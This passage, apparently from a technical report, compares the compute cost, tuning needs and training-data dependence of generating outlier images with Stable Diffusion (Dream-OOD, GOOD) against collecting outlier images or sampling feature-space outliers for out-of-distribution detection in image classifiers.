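| Dream-OOD, images | 26.8 | 38.8 |

*FPR95 in percent on ImageNet-100, lower is better; times and detection results from Du and colleagues.*

Feature-space outliers added at most about 12 minutes to ordinary training. Dream-OOD more than tripled training time and lowered FPR95 by 2.4 points compared with ReAct.

These are elapsed times, which depend on how many graphics cards (GPUs) ran at once. Du and colleagues used Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti cards but do not state how many. Generation time averages 0.36 seconds per picture. Stable Diffusion usually runs a large network dozens of times per picture, so several cards probably worked in parallel. The table shows the GPU time for different numbers of cards, and the GPU time needed to generate 1,000 pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes at the same speed.

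| Cards used | GPU time per picture | 100,000 pictures | 1 million pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 seconds | 10 GPU hours | 101 GPU hours |
| 8 | 2.9 seconds | 81 GPU hours | 808 GPU hours |
| 16 | 5.8 seconds | 162 GPU hours | 1,616 GPU hours |

*Calculated from the 10.1 hours that Du and colleagues report.*

In each case, generating a million pictures on the same equipment would take about 101 hours. At one dollar per GPU hour, this would cost between $101 and $1,616. Most companies could afford that, but it is far more expensive than sampling feature vectors.

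A developer may not need that many images. GOOD used about 23,000 for ImageNet-100, but each one probably takes longer to generate because the method calculates gradients through a classifier at every denoising step. For CIFAR-100, the smaller diffusion model that Gao and colleagues preferred also needed about a tenth of the computation.

Downloading an existing collection costs even less. The 300K Random Images take up less than one gigabyte uncompressed, because each is only 32 by 32 pixels. Developers can also reuse a collection for other classifiers if they check it for ID examples each time. Dream-OOD's pictures depend on the known classes, so a classifier with different classes needs a new set.

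### Tuning and checking

One round of generation is rarely enough. Du and colleagues, for example, tested six noise settings for Dream-OOD on ImageNet-100. If each test used all 100,000 images, the six rounds of generation and training would take about 112 hours. For all of ImageNet, generation alone would take about 606 hours on the same equipment.

Choosing among the settings also requires validation outliers that are separate from the test data. Hendrycks and colleagues used such outliers to choose the weight of the outlier loss. Gao and colleagues probably chose their weight for GOOD on the test data, because the AUROC of 96.28% and classification accuracy of 87.16% they use to justify it almost exactly match their final results. A developer who wants validation outliers that resemble real unfamiliar inputs may still have to collect some.

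Checking the generated pictures by hand would take far longer than generating them. At ten seconds per picture, one person working full-time would need about 16 months to check a million pictures, compared with three and a half weeks for 50,000 collected photographs.

For classifiers of everyday photographs, downloading a collection is cheaper than generating pictures, and the evidence that generated pictures work better is weak. Generation could save more work for medical scans or industrial parts, but Stable Diffusion learned from web pictures, so it is probably weakest on subjects that rarely appear on the web. VOS and NPOS avoid this problem because they calculate outliers from the ID data.

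### The data behind the generator

Du and colleagues describe Dream-OOD as needing only the ID data and their classes, but it also needs Stable Diffusion, which was trained on 5 billion captioned images from LAION-5B. That is 100,000 times the 50,000 photographs that were nearly enough for OE. Others had already done this work, and it serves everyone who uses the model. This saves an individual developer labour, but the method still depends on an enormous collection of real images.

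LAION-5B has had problems similar to those of 80 Million Tiny Images. LAION, the non-profit that assembled it, withdrew it in December 2023 after Stanford researchers reported that it contained links to suspected child sexual abuse images, and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. The versions of Stable Diffusion used for Dream-OOD and GOOD came out before the withdrawal, so the cleaning did not change them. A developer who generates outliers to avoid the problems of web collections still relies on a model trained on such a collection.

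Feature-space methods, CA and GANs trained only on ID pictures do not depend on outside images in this way. Comparisons between generators should account for this, because Dream-OOD and GOOD use far more information about the visual world than VOS does.

### Are the test classes still unfamiliar?

Researchers who train on collected outliers can remove the test classes from the outlier set. This is practically impossible for LAION-5B, the source of Stable Diffusion's training data, because it contains billions of web images. Dream-OOD's test sets for ImageNet-100 show plants, scenes and textures, and Stable Diffusion has almost certainly trained on many pictures of all three.

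The classifier trains only on the generated pictures, so what the generator has learned about a subject matters only if it affects those pictures. For example, an outlier based on "hen" could show a plant or a landscape from the test classes. The classifier would then have unintentionally trained on a subject that was supposed to be unfamiliar.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the generator's training data affect detection. Gao and colleagues attribute the poor results on textures to Stable Diffusion's training data, which they say make it hard for the model to produce pictures with similar features. They also acknowledge that relying on pretrained diffusion models may limit the variety of GOOD's outliers. If detection is worse for subjects that the generator produces badly, benchmarks of common web subjects may overestimate how well the classifier would detect something rare or new.

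Other results suggest that overlap with the test sets does not alone guarantee good detection. SynOE-OD usually did only slightly worse without the objects that also occurred in its test sets. Ilyas and colleagues could remove those objects because each outlier had a name. Dream-OOD's altered embeddings have no names, so the same check would require someone to label a sample of its pictures, remove those that show test classes and retrain the classifier.
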